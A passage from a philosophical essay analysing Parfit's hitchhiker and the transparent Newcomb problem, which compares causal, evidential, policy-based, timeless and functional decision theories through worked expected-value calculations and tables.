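Suppose the hitchhiker initially assigned probability s to ending up in this desert with this driver. If the hitchhiker's strategy influences the driver's reading, and two strategies differ only in what they prescribe on reaching town, then the one that prescribes paying is better by s × 979,010, so it is better whenever s is above zero. This comparison doesn't use the fact that the hitchhiker got a ride, although the hitchhiker needs that fact to know which decision problem they are in.

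The causal version needs the condition about influence because a driver can respond to a strategy only if it has some physical form before the reading, as Barnett's policy does. The evidential version needs only a correlation between the strategy and the reading.

Some people asked Meacham why agents should do what seemed reasonable according to their initial credences rather than their current ones. He replies that this objection is circular if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility in the standard way. He thinks the theory is justified to the extent that its verdicts are intuitively correct. This standard does not clearly favour the theory. Meacham himself lists one-boxing with transparent boxes among the counterintuitive results of the evidential version. He also lists a counterintuitive result of both versions, which is that an alcoholic should go to a bar she enjoys even if she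 expects to start drinking there. This follows because the theory ranks strategies as if the agent will carry them out, and the best strategy is to go and stay sober.

It is also unclear what the initial credences are. Meacham considers three possibilities:

- **The agent's first credences.** He finds this choice arbitrary. It would also be a problem for a hitchhiker whose first beliefs already included the ride, because they would then have no earlier beliefs from which paying looks better.
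- **The agent's "ur-priors".** These are the credences the agent ought to have with no evidence at all, and Meacham finds this the more attractive choice.
- **The initial credences of an ideal person in the agent's situation.** This would make the theory a kind of ideal observer theory.

Barnett objects to starting from no evidence. Following the philosopher Preston Greene, he argues that people reason about Newcomb's problem from an earlier time rather than from a state of ignorance. His own theory keeps the agent's current credences and removes only what she observed between adopting the policy and acting.

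A commenter on Nesov's post shows that whether an updateless agent should pay Omega can depend on its starting beliefs. The commenter imagines a second being, No-mega, that gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse to pay Omega. Suppose the agent will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. A policy of paying Omega is then worth 4,950(1 − p) dollars and a policy of refusing is worth 10,000p, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. An updateless agent that has just met Omega still has to consider how likely each meeting was beforehand, even though it now knows which being it met. The hitchhiker would likewise have to consider drivers who rescue only people who refuse to pay. The argument for paying therefore depends on such drivers being rare, which they presumably are.

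*Embedded Agency* raises the related problem that updateless reasoning makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation. Meacham's comprehensive strategies idealise agents in the same way. A real hitchhiker who has never thought about deserts or drivers could at best work out in town what they would have chosen earlier, and they would have to do it without letting their knowledge of the rescue influence the answer.

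### Could the passenger prove the driver wrong?

An agent who sees the result of a prediction before choosing may be able to make the prediction false on purpose, so some people doubt that such problems are consistent. Suppose the predictor in the transparent Newcomb problem fills the second box if and only if it predicts that the agent will take just that box. A contrary agent could decide to take both boxes if the second is full and only the second if it is empty. Any prediction about this agent would then be wrong. Lowering the predictor's accuracy to 99% does not help, because no predictor can be right 99% of the time about an agent who always does the opposite of what was predicted. A graph of the problem contains a loop, because the prediction depends on the act and the act depends on the prediction.

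Meacham excludes contrary agents from the game. MacDermott and colleagues, like Yudkowsky and Soares, instead have the predictor consider only what the agent would do on seeing a full box. This depends on the agent's decision rule, which already exists when the predictor predicts, so the loop disappears. The contrary agent would take both boxes on seeing a full one, so an accurate predictor leaves the second box empty. Its prediction remains correct even when the agent then takes only the empty box.

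The hitchhiker's case has a different weakness, because a person the driver leaves behind never gets to choose whether to pay. Suppose the driver predicts whether the person will in fact pay. With a refuser, the driver can be right only by expecting no payment and driving away. With a payer, either prediction would come true, since a driver who expects payment gives the ride and is paid, and one who expects none drives away and is not. This version is consistent, but it does not settle whether payers get home. The solution is again to have the driver predict what the person would do on reaching town. The accuracy r must then measure how often the driver is right about that, including when the person never gets there.

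Even after this repair, a perfect driver creates a puzzle for the passenger. Refusers never reach town, so a passenger who is certain that the driver is perfect can infer that they will pay, and when they consider refusing, they are considering something that will not happen. Barnett's calculation avoids this because it compares a policy that leads to town with one that leads to death in the desert. If the driver is right 99% of the time, one refuser in a hundred does reach town, so a passenger in town can consistently suppose that they will refuse. The calculation that uses the fact of the ride is then well defined too, but it still disagrees with Barnett's. Assuming an imperfect driver therefore makes the case for refusing coherent, but does not establish that the passenger should use the fact of the ride.

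*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) lists conditions that a genuine Newcomb problem must meet. One is that, for each act, nothing the agent knows should change their probability that the prediction is correct. The passenger in town already knows that the driver predicted they would pay, so the prediction is certainly right if they pay and certainly wrong if they refuse, and the 99% figure no longer applies to their choice. An agent with transparent boxes can also see the prediction, so by Neal's standard neither of them faces a Newcomb problem.

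### Is the passenger really in town?

With some predictors, the passenger in town might not know whether they have been given a ride. Neal argues that nobody could predict people's choices almost perfectly without simulating their thoughts. If functionalism is true, so that the right mental organisation is enough for consciousness, the simulated person would be conscious and could not tell that they were in a simulation. Neal concludes that even CDT then recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem with closed boxes, because the person choosing may be the simulation whose choice determines the prediction.

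The same reasoning could apply to a driver who simulates the hitchhiker's arrival in town. Let s be the probability the hitchhiker assigns to being the simulated one, and suppose they care about what happens to the real one. If they are simulated, paying causes the driver to rescue the real hitchhiker, which is worth at least 999,000, and refusing causes the real hitchhiker's death. If they are real, paying costs 1,000. A causal reasoner should therefore pay if s × 999,000 > (1 − s) × 1,000, which holds when s is above 0.1%. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) studies this approach more generally, by combining CDT with different theories of what agents should believe about which situation they are in.

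This argument for paying is fully causal, and the passenger does not have to ignore anything they know. But it works only if the driver might be simulating the hitchhiker, and only if the simulated hitchhiker cares about the real one, which a perfectly selfish person might not. A driver who just reads faces does not create a second hitchhiker, so a passenger who has met an ordinary driver does not have this reason to doubt that the ride took place.

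## How does the reasoning that takes one box in Newcomb's problem lead the hitchhiker to pay?

With an ordinary driver, an argument for paying has to work for a passenger who is certainly in town. Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, and the functional decision theory that he and Soares later developed from it, offer such an argument. An agent who follows either theory asks what would follow if their decision procedure, applied to this situation, gave a different output, rather than what paying would cause or what an earlier state of their brain would have caused. In Newcomb's problem the predictor has worked out what that procedure would do, so an agent who supposes that it outputs "one box" also supposes that the opaque box is probably full. The hitchhiker can reason about the driver in the same way.

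### Two calculators and a missing common cause

*Timeless Decision Theory* introduces the idea with two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, that are about to multiply 678 by 987. Someone inspects both machines transistor by transistor but doesn't do the multiplication. They have heard that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168 and think the two equally likely. They might pay $1 for a ticket that wins $10 if the Mongolian calculator shows 669,186, and $1 for a ticket that wins $10 if the one on Neptune shows 669,168. But they wouldn't pay even ten cents for a ticket that wins $100 if both happen, because they expect the calculators to show the same answer.

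An ordinary causal graph can't represent these beliefs. Once someone knows the physical state of each calculator, the two screens are independent in the graph, even if the calculators came from the same factory. The $100 ticket would then have a one in four chance of winning and be worth $25. Yudkowsky therefore adds a node for the result of 678 × 987, with an arrow to each screen. The node represents the observer's uncertainty about what follows from things they already know, rather than a physical influence on the circuits. He argues that this uncertainty behaves in a graph just like uncertainty about a cause.

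He then treats a decision as the result of a calculation. In his version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor copies an agent called Andy at 7 a.m. and runs the copy to see which boxes it takes. Andy chooses at 8 a.m. Someone who knew Andy's complete state at 7 a.m., but hadn't worked out what he would choose, would still expect Andy and the copy to choose alike. The graph therefore needs a logical node for the output of Andy's decision procedure, with arrows to Andy's choice and the copy's choice.

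Yudkowsky and Soares say that both choices "subjunctively depend" on this output. Ordinary causation is a special case of this relation. For example, a scribe who copies what a calculator shows would write something different if the display were different. A coincidence doesn't create subjunctive dependence. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, choosing a green one in Paris would leave the one in Tokyo pink. When a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, nothing predicts the smoker's decision, so cancer doesn't depend on the output of the smoker's procedure. An agent following functional decision theory can therefore smoke in that case and still take one box in Newcomb's problem.

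### The hitchhiker's graph with a logical node

Let Output be what the hitchhiker's decision procedure returns when they are in town and know that the driver gave them a ride. Its value is either "pay" or "refuse". The arrows are:

- Output → Forecast → Reading → Ride → Value
- Output → Pay → Value
- Ride → Pay

Forecast is the hitchhiker's own expectation, while still in the desert, of what they will do in town. To form it, they have to work out what their decision procedure would return in town, and the driver then reads the answer in their face. The driver can therefore respond to the procedure's output without knowing any decision theory.

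In a simplified notation, the functional formula is

EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(F(x) = a)) · U(o),

where F(x) is the output of the agent's procedure F when the agent has observed x. The CDT formula intervenes on the act and conditions on x. The functional formula intervenes on F(x) instead, and x serves only to pick out which output the agent is choosing. A hitchhiker who had watched the driver leave would intervene on a different node.

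The output affects both the driver's reading and the payment, so the expected values are again 989,010 for "pay" and 10,000 for "refuse", and the hitchhiker pays. Barnett's agent gets the same values by intervening on a physical policy, but it needs a separate rule to disregard its knowledge of the ride.

A causal reasoner will object that once the hitchhiker is in town, refusing is better by 1,000 whatever the driver did. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this comparison changes the act but holds fixed the output of the procedure that produces it. They liken this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3,159 for 6,288 + 1,048 while the sum is still 7,336. If everything that depends on the output changes with it, refusing is usually much worse. They conclude that each theory has its own standard for when one option beats another in every case, so this kind of argument can't decide between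 the theories. That weakens a familiar argument for refusing without giving an independent argument for paying.

### The same numbers with two transparent boxes

Yudkowsky and Soares don't calculate the hitchhiker's expected values, but they do calculate those for the transparent Newcomb problem. The graph has one logical node for what the agent's procedure returns on seeing a full box and another for what it returns on seeing an empty one. The prediction determines what the agent sees, and so which of these outputs controls the act. Let q be the probability that the agent would take both boxes on seeing the second one empty. For an agent who sees it full, the expected values are:

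- leaving the $1,000 behind: 990,000 + 10q
- taking both boxes: 10,010 + 990q

An agent who sees an empty box should take the $1,000, so q should be 1. The values are then 990,010 and 11,000. Subtracting 1,000 from each, as in the earlier comparison of payoffs, gives the hitchhiker's values of 989,010 and 10,000.

These figures depend on counting cases in which the box is empty, although the agent can see that it is full. The paper introduces the calculation with an expression that includes the observation of a full box, which could suggest that the agent conditions on that observation. An agent who did so would take both boxes.

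In both problems, the agent gets the benefit only if someone predicts that they will give up 1,000 after receiving it. This match supports the claim that the two problems are equivalent. The threat of death and the betrayal of a rescuer, which Yudkowsky and Soares blame for the conflicting intuitions, shouldn't affect a selfish agent's calculation once the payoffs are fixed. Someone who would pay the driver but take both boxes has to find another relevant difference.

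They offer this explanation as a possibility and don't test it. One could remove both features by imagining a bus with no driver and no way to enforce the fare. Its automatic door opens only if a scanner predicts that the person will pay at the other end. If their explanation is right, fewer people should think it rational to pay for this bus than to pay the driver, even if the stakes are in the same proportion.

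Functional reasoning can lead to much larger losses than the hitchhiker's payment. In another of their cases, a blackmailer has information that would cost the agent $1,000,000 if published. She starts a program that will publish it unless the agent sends her $1,000, but only if she predicts that the agent will pay. A functional agent refuses even after receiving the blackmail letter, because a procedure that outputs refusal makes such letters rare. If the blackmailer has a 0.09% chance of wrongly expecting a refuser to pay, refusers lose $900 on average and payers lose $1,000, so the functional agent still refuses. A refuser who receives a letter through such a mistake loses $1,000,000 by following a procedure that saves $100 on average. The hitchhiker gives up only 1,000, after a rescue worth 1,000,000.

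### Does a timeless agent have to be updateless?

The functional formula never conditions on the ride, so it leaves no doubt about what the passenger should do. Timeless decision theory is less clear, and people have disagreed about whether a timeless agent would pay. Yudkowsky's post *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* gives a formula that amounts to

EU(a) = Σ P(this computation yields a □→ o | rest of the universe) · U(o).

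The symbol □→ means "if this were so, that would be so". The result depends on what the agent holds fixed when it imagines a different output.

Under Yudkowsky's rule, the agent takes the starting state of its computation as given and draws no new conclusions about anything upstream of the logical node that represents its output. It works out everything downstream of that node again for each possible output, even if it has already seen what happened.

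He explains the upstream half of the rule with an agent who can choose an act worth 6 or an act worth 7. The agent works out that one act is worth 7, then supposes it chooses the other. Since it knows it always picks the best act, it infers that the other must be worth at least 7, which contradicts what it knows. Intervening on the output prevents this, because the agent then doesn't treat its imagined choice as evidence about the reasons for that choice.

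The hitchhiker's ride is downstream of the output, so a timeless agent in town reasons that if it had decided to refuse to pay, the driver would have left it in the desert. Refusing therefore has a low expected value even after the agent has arrived. Yudkowsky says that this requires no precommitment and works even if the agent didn't know about the prediction when the driver made it.

Others think a timeless agent would refuse. In their view, it has already updated on the fact that the driver brought it to town, so its output can no longer affect the ride and paying only loses money. Some also argue that any theory that recommends paying the driver must also recommend paying in *Counterfactual Mugging*, where Omega asks for $100 after a coin has landed tails. They reason that an agent will refuse in both cases if it uses what it has seen and pay in both if it doesn't.

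The two sides have different procedures in mind:

- **Conditioning on everything:** The agent sets the output and then discards every case that doesn't match what it has seen. As with a policy, this makes refusing better by 1,000 once the ride is known. The agent refuses to pay the driver or Omega. The six-theory classification described earlier calls this an updateful functional theory.
- **Recomputing what is downstream:** The agent holds fixed what its output doesn't affect and works out everything else again. It pays the driver, because the ride depends on the output. It refuses Omega, because the coin would have landed tails whatever its procedure returned.
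- **Updateless choice:** The agent conditions on neither the ride nor the coin. It pays both the driver and Omega.

The critics are right about an agent that conditions on everything, but Yudkowsky describes a different procedure. His rule allows a timeless agent to pay the driver without being updateless, and shows that an agent can treat the two cases differently. The functional theory of Yudkowsky and Soares is updateless, so it differs from his earlier theory in the Omega case, although both recommend paying the driver.

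### What the ride says about the driver

A general reason to be careful about conditioning on something one's own choice affects supports the recomputation rule, so the rule need not be an arbitrary exception for the ride. In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern uses the term "exotic evidence" for evidence about a variable that agents regard as causally downstream of their choice. Causal theorists often assume that an intervention is independent of everything it doesn't affect. Stern points out that the standard condition on causal graphs no longer guarantees this independence when the agent has exotic evidence.

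In the hitchhiker's case, conditioning on the ride can break the independence between the hitchhiker's output and the driver's accuracy. The output doesn't affect whether the driver reads the hitchhiker correctly, and before the ride the probability of a correct reading is 99% for payers and refusers alike. But a passenger who sets the output and then conditions on the ride must conclude that the driver was right if the output is "pay" and wrong if it is "refuse". They are comparing the options as though they could choose whether the driver had made a mistake. Recomputing whether the ride happens under each output avoids this, because the passenger can use the same probability of a correct reading for both.

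Stern argues in *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice* that theorists who treat choices as interventions need a new way of updating on exotic evidence to capture causal reasoning. Part of the difficulty for the hitchhiker is that the ride can be evidence about Accuracy even if the passenger doesn't hold the ride fixed. When Yudkowsky states his rule, he doesn't say whether the passenger may use the evidence this way, so the following calculation extends the rule.

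Suppose the passenger first uses the ride to revise the probability that the driver was right, and then recomputes the ride for each output. If they had thought they were equally likely to pay or refuse, the probability remains 99% and nothing changes. But suppose they had given themselves only a 0.5% chance of being a payer. The ride then looks more like a mistake, and the probability that the driver was right falls to about 33%:

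(0.005 × 0.99) / (0.005 × 0.99 + 0.995 × 0.01) ≈ 0.33

Paying is now worth about 332,000 and refusing about 668,000, because a driver who misread a payer would have left them behind. The passenger refuses, as they expected. The break-even point is an initial probability of paying of about 1%, so most hitchhikers would still pay. However, the ride can give someone who starts out almost certain that they will refuse a reason to refuse. Using the original 99% for the driver's accuracy avoids this, but then the passenger has to ignore both the ride and what it reveals about the driver's reading.

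### Recomputing from a physical policy

The recomputation rule can use a physical policy node instead of a logical node. Neither Yudkowsky nor Barnett applies it this way, so doing so would further extend their theories.

If the passenger intervenes on the policy that was in their brain when the driver read them, they recompute whether they get the ride, because the ride depends causally on that policy. With the original 99% accuracy, they calculate the same values as Barnett's agent and pay. In Barnett's coin-toss case, the policy doesn't influence the coin, so an agent who has seen tails holds that result fixed and refuses to give the psychologist $5.

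A causal theory can therefore recommend paying the driver without using logical nodes and without making the agent ignore everything observed since the policy came into existence. Its verdicts match those of the narrower rule considered earlier, under which agents ignore only the observations that their policy influenced. Recomputation provides a reason to ignore only those observations. Causal reasoners already let the effects of an option vary and hold everything else fixed. When the intervention is moved to the policy, the ride becomes one of those effects, but the coin's outcome stays fixed.

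The combination still has problems. In the card game described earlier, Alice's policy doesn't affect which card she draws, so she would show a low card, although before the draw she would want to bind herself to hide it. The combination also keeps the main weakness of Barnett's theory. Recomputation specifies what to hold fixed after the agent intervenes on a policy, but it doesn't explain why the agent should intervene on a past policy at all.

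### A driver who has never seen the hitchhiker's face

With an ordinary driver, it makes little difference whether the node is logical or physical. The driver learns about the output only through the hitchhiker's brain, so a policy located there can explain both the driver's reading and the payment. The two accounts differ when two people carry out the same procedure but share no physical policy. In the earlier case with two designers, Barnett's agent defects against its separately built twin, while a functional agent cooperates because the same output determines both choices.

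The same disagreement can arise over the hitchhiker if the driver invented a decision procedure on her own and correctly guesses that the hitchhiker follows the same one. Without looking at the hitchhiker's face, she works out on paper what the procedure returns for someone who has reached town, and gives a ride if the answer is "pay". Her prediction depends on the output of the hitchhiker's procedure but on nothing in the hitchhiker's brain. A functional agent would pay her, whereas Barnett's agent would refuse, however reliable she was. If she and the hitchhiker had both learned the procedure from the same textbook, Barnett could treat the textbook as the policy node, and his agent would pay. Yudkowsky sees no need for a common source. He thinks the driver can predict payment just from knowing that the hitchhiker is a timeless decision theorist, because the calculation isn't very complicated.

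| Theory | Driver reads faces | Driver works out the answer independently | Coin-toss case, after tails | Separately built twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett's policy theory | pays | refuses | pays | defects |
| Physical policy with recomputation | pays | refuses | refuses | defects |
| Timeless theory with recomputation | pays | pays | refuses | cooperates |
| Functional decision theory | pays | pays | pays | cooperates |

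Whether a theory uses a logical or a physical node determines what the agent does in the independent driver and twin cases, while its treatment of observations determines what the agent does in the coin case. All four theories recommend paying a driver who reads faces, so we can't use that case to tell which of them is right.

The logical node has an advantage with the independent driver. Barnett rejected ordinary CDT mainly because it ignores the reliable match between an agent's choice and a prediction. The independent driver's prediction matches just as reliably, though the hitchhiker may not know how the driver learned the procedure. A functional agent doesn't need to know this, but it does need to know that the driver has worked out the procedure's output correctly, and it must be able to say what would be different if that output were different.

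### What if a fixed procedure gave a different answer?

A decision procedure, in this sense, is a mathematical function, so it always returns the same output given the same beliefs, goals and observations. If the hitchhiker's procedure returns "pay", it is logically impossible for it to return "refuse", just as it is impossible for 6,288 and 1,048 to add up to 3,159. To calculate the value of refusing, a functional agent has to suppose that the procedure returns "refuse" anyway, and there is no accepted theory of what else would be true in that case.

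Barnett thinks this is a decisive objection. In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction. From the false supposition that the procedure returns "refuse", someone could derive that the driver leaves the hitchhiker in the desert or, just as validly, that the driver gives them a ride and two million dollars. The theory would then recommend whatever act the agent happened to prove good things about. Barnett also asks what the agent may hold fixed, since it isn't obvious why the rest of mathematics should stay the same if one mathematical fact is different.

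An agent who intervenes on a graph avoids part of this problem, because the graph specifies what changes and the agent doesn't have to derive it by logic. The hitchhiker's graph has an arrow from Output to Reading and none from Output to the rules of arithmetic, so supposing a different output changes only the reading and what follows from it. But someone has to decide where the arrows go. Yudkowsky and Soares note that researchers can work out the arrows in ordinary causal graphs from observation and experiment. The two have no such method for logical dependence, and they describe finding one as perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. The arrows are fairly easy to place when the driver reads faces, but much harder when the driver uses a rough approximation of the hitchhiker's procedure, or a different procedure that usually gives the same answer.

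Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians often reason sensibly about what would follow if an unproved statement were false, even though it may turn out to be necessarily true. The agent also needs to answer only a narrow range of questions, such as how a driver's prediction would change if the agent's procedure returned something else. People seem to manage this when they ask what others expect of them.

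The comparison with mathematicians works best for agents who don't yet know what they will do. *Timeless Decision Theory* uses Fermat's last theorem as an example. Before it was proved, people could reason coherently about a world in which it was false, but the proof showed that this supposition leads to a contradiction. Similarly, a timeless agent who is still deciding imagines some impossible worlds without knowing which ones are impossible. Yudkowsky thinks even the smallest doubt about the decision is enough for this. A hitchhiker who had proved that their own procedure returns "pay" would have no such doubt, so we would need another account of what they imagine when they consider refusing.

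Ordinary causal reasoners may face a similar problem. In a deterministic world, a causal agent can perform only one of the acts it compares, so Yudkowsky and Soares argue that causal and functional agents have equal difficulty explaining what they control. This is a fair reply to the charge that only functional agents imagine things that can't happen, but the impossibilities are of different kinds. A passenger whose past determines that they will pay could have refused if the past, or the laws of nature, had been slightly different, whereas no difference in the past would change what a given function returns for a given input.

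This suggests supposing instead that the hitchhiker uses a different procedure, which is possible. Yudkowsky and Soares say this doesn't help, because the driver predicted the procedure the hitchhiker actually uses. To get the right result, the agent would have to imagine that everyone who predicts the actual procedure predicts as if it behaved like the new one, which brings back the original problem. Barnett still prefers to imagine a different procedure, and his physical policy node answers their objection in cases where the predictor examined the agent. We can suppose without contradiction that if the hitchhiker's brain had contained a different policy, their face would have looked different and the driver would have read it differently. This answer doesn't work if the driver worked everything out on paper, because changing the hitchhiker's brain wouldn't change her calculation. The hitchhiker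 needs a theory of impossible suppositions only if they want to treat that calculation as depending on their choice.

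## When does the answer depend on what the agent believes about its past?

A passenger who pays because the ride depended on their policy, decision or procedure must believe that it did. So far we have assumed that the passenger knows what the driver responded to. Real passengers may be unsure what they decided in the desert, whether they decided anything there, or how the driver made the choice. An ordinary causal reasoner can ignore these doubts unless they change what the reasoner expects to happen after paying or refusing. Under the other theories, the same doubts can change whether the passenger should pay.

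### A gym discount the agent may have missed

Barnett explores this kind of doubt with an example without a predictor. On 1 January a woman can buy a year's gym membership for $600, and it is worth $550 to her. The year before, the gym promised a $100 discount to anyone who filled in a form saying they intended to join, and she can't remember whether she filled it in. Barnett credits Greaves with the idea of an agent who is uncertain about her own earlier acts, but the gym example is his own.

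If she sent the form, she gains $50 by joining. If she didn't, she loses $50. With a probability p that she sent it, joining is worth

50p − 50(1 − p) = 100p − 50

and declining is worth nothing, so she should join only if p is at least 0.5. An ordinary causal reasoner gets this answer by treating the form as part of a fixed past.

While the form was still available, the best plan was to send it and then join. Under a theory on which people should act as they would have precommitted to act, it therefore seems that she should join even if she probably forgot the form. At p = 0.1, she would expect to lose $40. Barnett concludes that it isn't always rational to act as though one had made a commitment, even if making it would have been rational.

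Barnett's own theory avoids the loss because it distinguishes policies only by the act the agent is now choosing, so a policy of joining doesn't specify whether she sent the form. Barnett assigns the same probability, p, to her having sent it under the policies of joining and declining, and joining is again worth 100p − 50.

A critic could ask why the policies should leave out sending the form. If "send the form and join" were a policy, and the agent were certain to have followed whatever policy she chose, then choosing it would make the discount certain, and she would join regardless of what she remembered. Leaving out the form can therefore look like an ad hoc way to get the right answer. Barnett replies that it is no more contrived than the problem itself. He says that someone who is unsure whether she sent the form is in effect treating that act as independent of the policy she now controls.

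But people can be unsure about something their policy influenced. Suppose the habits that lead people to join in January also led them to send the form, so that 90% of joiners sent it and only 10% of decliners did. The woman thinks she is equally likely to be either kind of person, so p is 0.5. An ordinary causal reasoner is then indifferent between joining and declining. But if she believes her policy influenced whether she sent the form, a policy of joining is worth 100 × 0.9 − 50 = $40, even though she is just as unsure whether she sent it.

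Leaving out the form is therefore reasonable if she thinks her present policy didn't influence it, perhaps because a receptionist handed it to her. Uncertainty about her past acts is a poor test by itself. Barnett says his theory follows the precommitment principle only when the agent is certain about her past acts. Taken literally, this means a woman who is certain she forgot the form should join and lose $50, while one who thinks there is a 40% chance she sent it should decline. If her policy had no influence on the form, she should decline in both cases.

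### Four passengers at the cash machine

The hitchhiker's case raises the same question about which parts of the past depend on the present choice. Consider four passengers, each of whom got a ride from a driver who reads faces with 99% accuracy:

- The decided passenger made up their mind in the desert to pay.
- The late thinker never considered paying until they reached town.
- The convert followed ordinary CDT in the desert and came to accept a rival theory during the ride.
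- The forgetful passenger has only a hazy memory of the desert.

| Passenger | Ordinary CDT | Spohn's theory | Barnett's policy theory | Functional decision theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decided | refuse | pay | pay | pay |
| Late thinker | refuse | pay if already committed | pay if the policy already existed | pay if the driver's reading depended on the output |
| Convert | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse |
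| Forgetful | refuse | refuse if they must decide again | pay if the driver may have read the policy | pay if the reading may have depended on the output |

The decided passenger has made the early decision that Spohn describes, and Spohn's theory supports paying as long as the passenger believes that this decision still stands. Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, offer a related argument for taking one box in Newcomb's problem. They describe a decision as an extended process, like a golf swing, which has to include a follow-through after the ball is in flight. A rational person's states of mind are coherent over time, and this coherence gives the choice and the prediction a common cause. Paying in town would then be the follow-through of a decision that began in the desert. But the ball goes just as far if someone grabs the club right after impact, and a passenger who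 changes their mind at the cash machine has likewise still had the ride.

The late thinker made no such decision, but on Barnett's theory they can still pay, as long as they believe that whatever now determines their choice was already in their brain when the driver looked. This is plausible if they choose from long habit, but less so if they are about to follow advice from someone they met in town.

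*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) compares two causal interventions for agents that act over many steps, one on the next act and one on the whole policy from that step onwards. The two give the same values, because a causal intervention on future acts provides no extra evidence. A hitchhiker who resolves only in town to pay all rescuers from now on therefore gets the same advice about this driver as an ordinary causal reasoner. To get different advice, the hitchhiker has to believe that the driver encountered the policy in the desert.

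A functional agent needs to know how the driver formed the prediction. In the graph used earlier, the driver read the hitchhiker's forecast of their own action, but the late thinker never made one. The driver might instead have worked out how such a person would reason, or have noticed a facial feature that tends to accompany honesty. The agent should pay if the driver worked out the reasoning and refuse if the driver relied on the facial feature, even if both methods are 99% accurate. Pollock (2009), in *A resource-bounded agent addresses the Newcomb problem*, argues that the usual arguments about Newcomb's problem are incomplete until they account for how the predictor makes the prediction. He thinks doing so supports a form of CDT.

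The convert adopted a new way of deciding in the car, after the driver had read them. On Barnett's theory, the policy node is the earliest thing that implements the procedure the agent now uses, so here the node didn't exist until the agent was in the car. The ride doesn't depend on it, so refusing to pay is better by 1,000. A functional agent also refuses if the driver's reading depended only on the old procedure. This is awkward for anyone who accepted one of these theories because it recommends paying in Parfit's hitchhiker. The theory doesn't tell them to pay the driver who has just rescued them.

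A hitchhiker who converts to functional decision theory should pay if the driver foresaw the conversion. For example, a driver might play every hitchhiker a lecture on the theory and be good at predicting whom it will persuade. The driver's prediction in the desert would then take into account how the hitchhiker revises their way of deciding, and this could count as the policy they had before converting.

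The timing of the change also matters to causal agents that can rewrite themselves. Arbital's *Son of CDT* is named after the agent that a causal agent would write if it expected the new agent to face Newcomb's problem. Soares and Fallenstein's retro blackmail case illustrates that rewriting doesn't help with problems that began in the agent's past. A causal hitchhiker who could rewrite themselves in the car would therefore become someone who pays drivers who look at them after the rewriting, but not the current driver, who looked before it. If they later forgot when the rewriting took place, they would have to work out whether it came before the driver looked.

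The forgetful passenger may not remember whether they decided to pay. On Spohn's theory, this matters if it means they have to decide again in town. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) similarly says that an agent can commit her future self to a decision unless that self doesn't remember the commitment or has different preferences. In its example, Sleeping Beauty may wake on Monday and again on Tuesday, when she won't remember the first awakening. On Sunday she can commit both later selves, but on Monday she can't commit her Tuesday self.

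For an ordinary causal reasoner, forgetting a contract makes a difference, but forgetting an unenforced decision does not. Suppose the passenger may have signed the contract described earlier, which imposes a fine of 1,500 for refusing. If p is the probability that they signed it, refusing is worth 1,000,000 − 1,500p and paying is worth 999,000, so they should pay if p is above two thirds. As in the gym example, the past act matters because it affects what the agent will pay now.

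On Barnett's theory, the passenger doesn't have to remember a decision, because a policy can influence a driver without anyone remembering it. But the passenger may also have forgotten why the driver stopped, and perhaps the driver rescues everyone.

### How sure does the passenger have to be?

Barnett doesn't calculate how much doubt of this kind his theory can tolerate, so the following example is an addition to it. Let q be the passenger's credence that the driver responded to the very policy they are now choosing. Otherwise, suppose that the rescue was certain whatever their policy. The driver reads policies with 99% accuracy, and the passenger doesn't condition on having been rescued. The expected values are:

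- paying: 989,010q + 999,000(1 − q)
- refusing: 10,000q + 1,000,000(1 − q)

Paying is better by 980,010q − 1,000, so the passenger should pay if q is above about 0.00102. Even a passenger who is 99.8% sure that the driver would have rescued anyone should still pay.

Like the driver's break-even accuracy, this threshold is low because the fare is small. With a fare of 500,000, q would have to exceed about 0.51. The driver's accuracy matters less, since at the original fare the threshold is still only about 0.005 even with an accuracy of 0.6.

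Such a low threshold makes the passenger easy to exploit. Suppose a stranger at the cash machine says she arranged the rescue only because she had studied the passenger and predicted that they would give her 1,000. If the passenger thinks there is a 0.2% chance that this is true, and that her prediction would have been 99% accurate, then by the same calculation they should pay her, whereas an ordinary causal reasoner would give her nothing. A policy theory can take into account that paying such people attracts impostors, but even if the policy led to ten payments instead of one, the threshold would rise only to about 1%.

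### Should the rescue change that credence?

A driver who rescues everyone was certain to stop, but one who reads policies might have driven on. So unless the passenger was sure of being a payer, the rescue is evidence that the driver rescues everyone, which lowers q.

Let m be the probability the passenger assigned, before the ride, to having a policy of paying. A driver who reads policies with 99% accuracy rescues the passenger with probability 0.01 + 0.98m. If m is 0.5, the probability of rescue is 0.5, and an initial q of 0.5 falls to one third after the rescue.

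The table gives the lowest initial q at which paying is at least as good as refusing. In the middle row, the passenger first uses the rescue as evidence to revise their beliefs about the driver's method and accuracy. They then apply the recomputation rule, under which the ride can depend on the policy.

| How the passenger uses the rescue | m = 0.95 | m = 0.5 | m = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
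| Learns about the driver, then recomputes the ride | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.024 |
| Holds the ride fixed | always refuses | always refuses | always refuses |

A passenger who expected to pay learns little from the rescue. One who thought there was only a 5% chance that they would pay has to start out much more confident that the driver reads policies, though the required probability is still low, at 2.4%.

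Barnett's veil of ignorance appears to support the top row, because the rescue happens after the policy comes into existence. But his theory must also let agents use some evidence of this kind, because it protects them from the dishonest psychologist, who tosses the coin until it lands tails, only if they can use evidence about which problem they face.

One could treat the driver's method as part of the decision problem, which the passenger may learn about, or as another variable whose value the passenger should ignore. Suppose the passenger hears in town that the driver rescued forty people that night and that thirty-nine kept the money. It would be strange to ignore this. The recomputation rule lets the passenger use this evidence, because their policy doesn't influence the driver's method, but it still doesn't let them treat the ride as fixed.

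### Before and after the driver looks

Burgess, in *The Newcomb problem*, gives a different causal treatment that divides the problem into two stages. In the first, the predictor has not yet gained the information behind the prediction, so the agent can still influence whether the million goes into the box and should commit to taking one box. In the second, the predictor has that information, so the agent can no longer influence what goes into the box and should take both.

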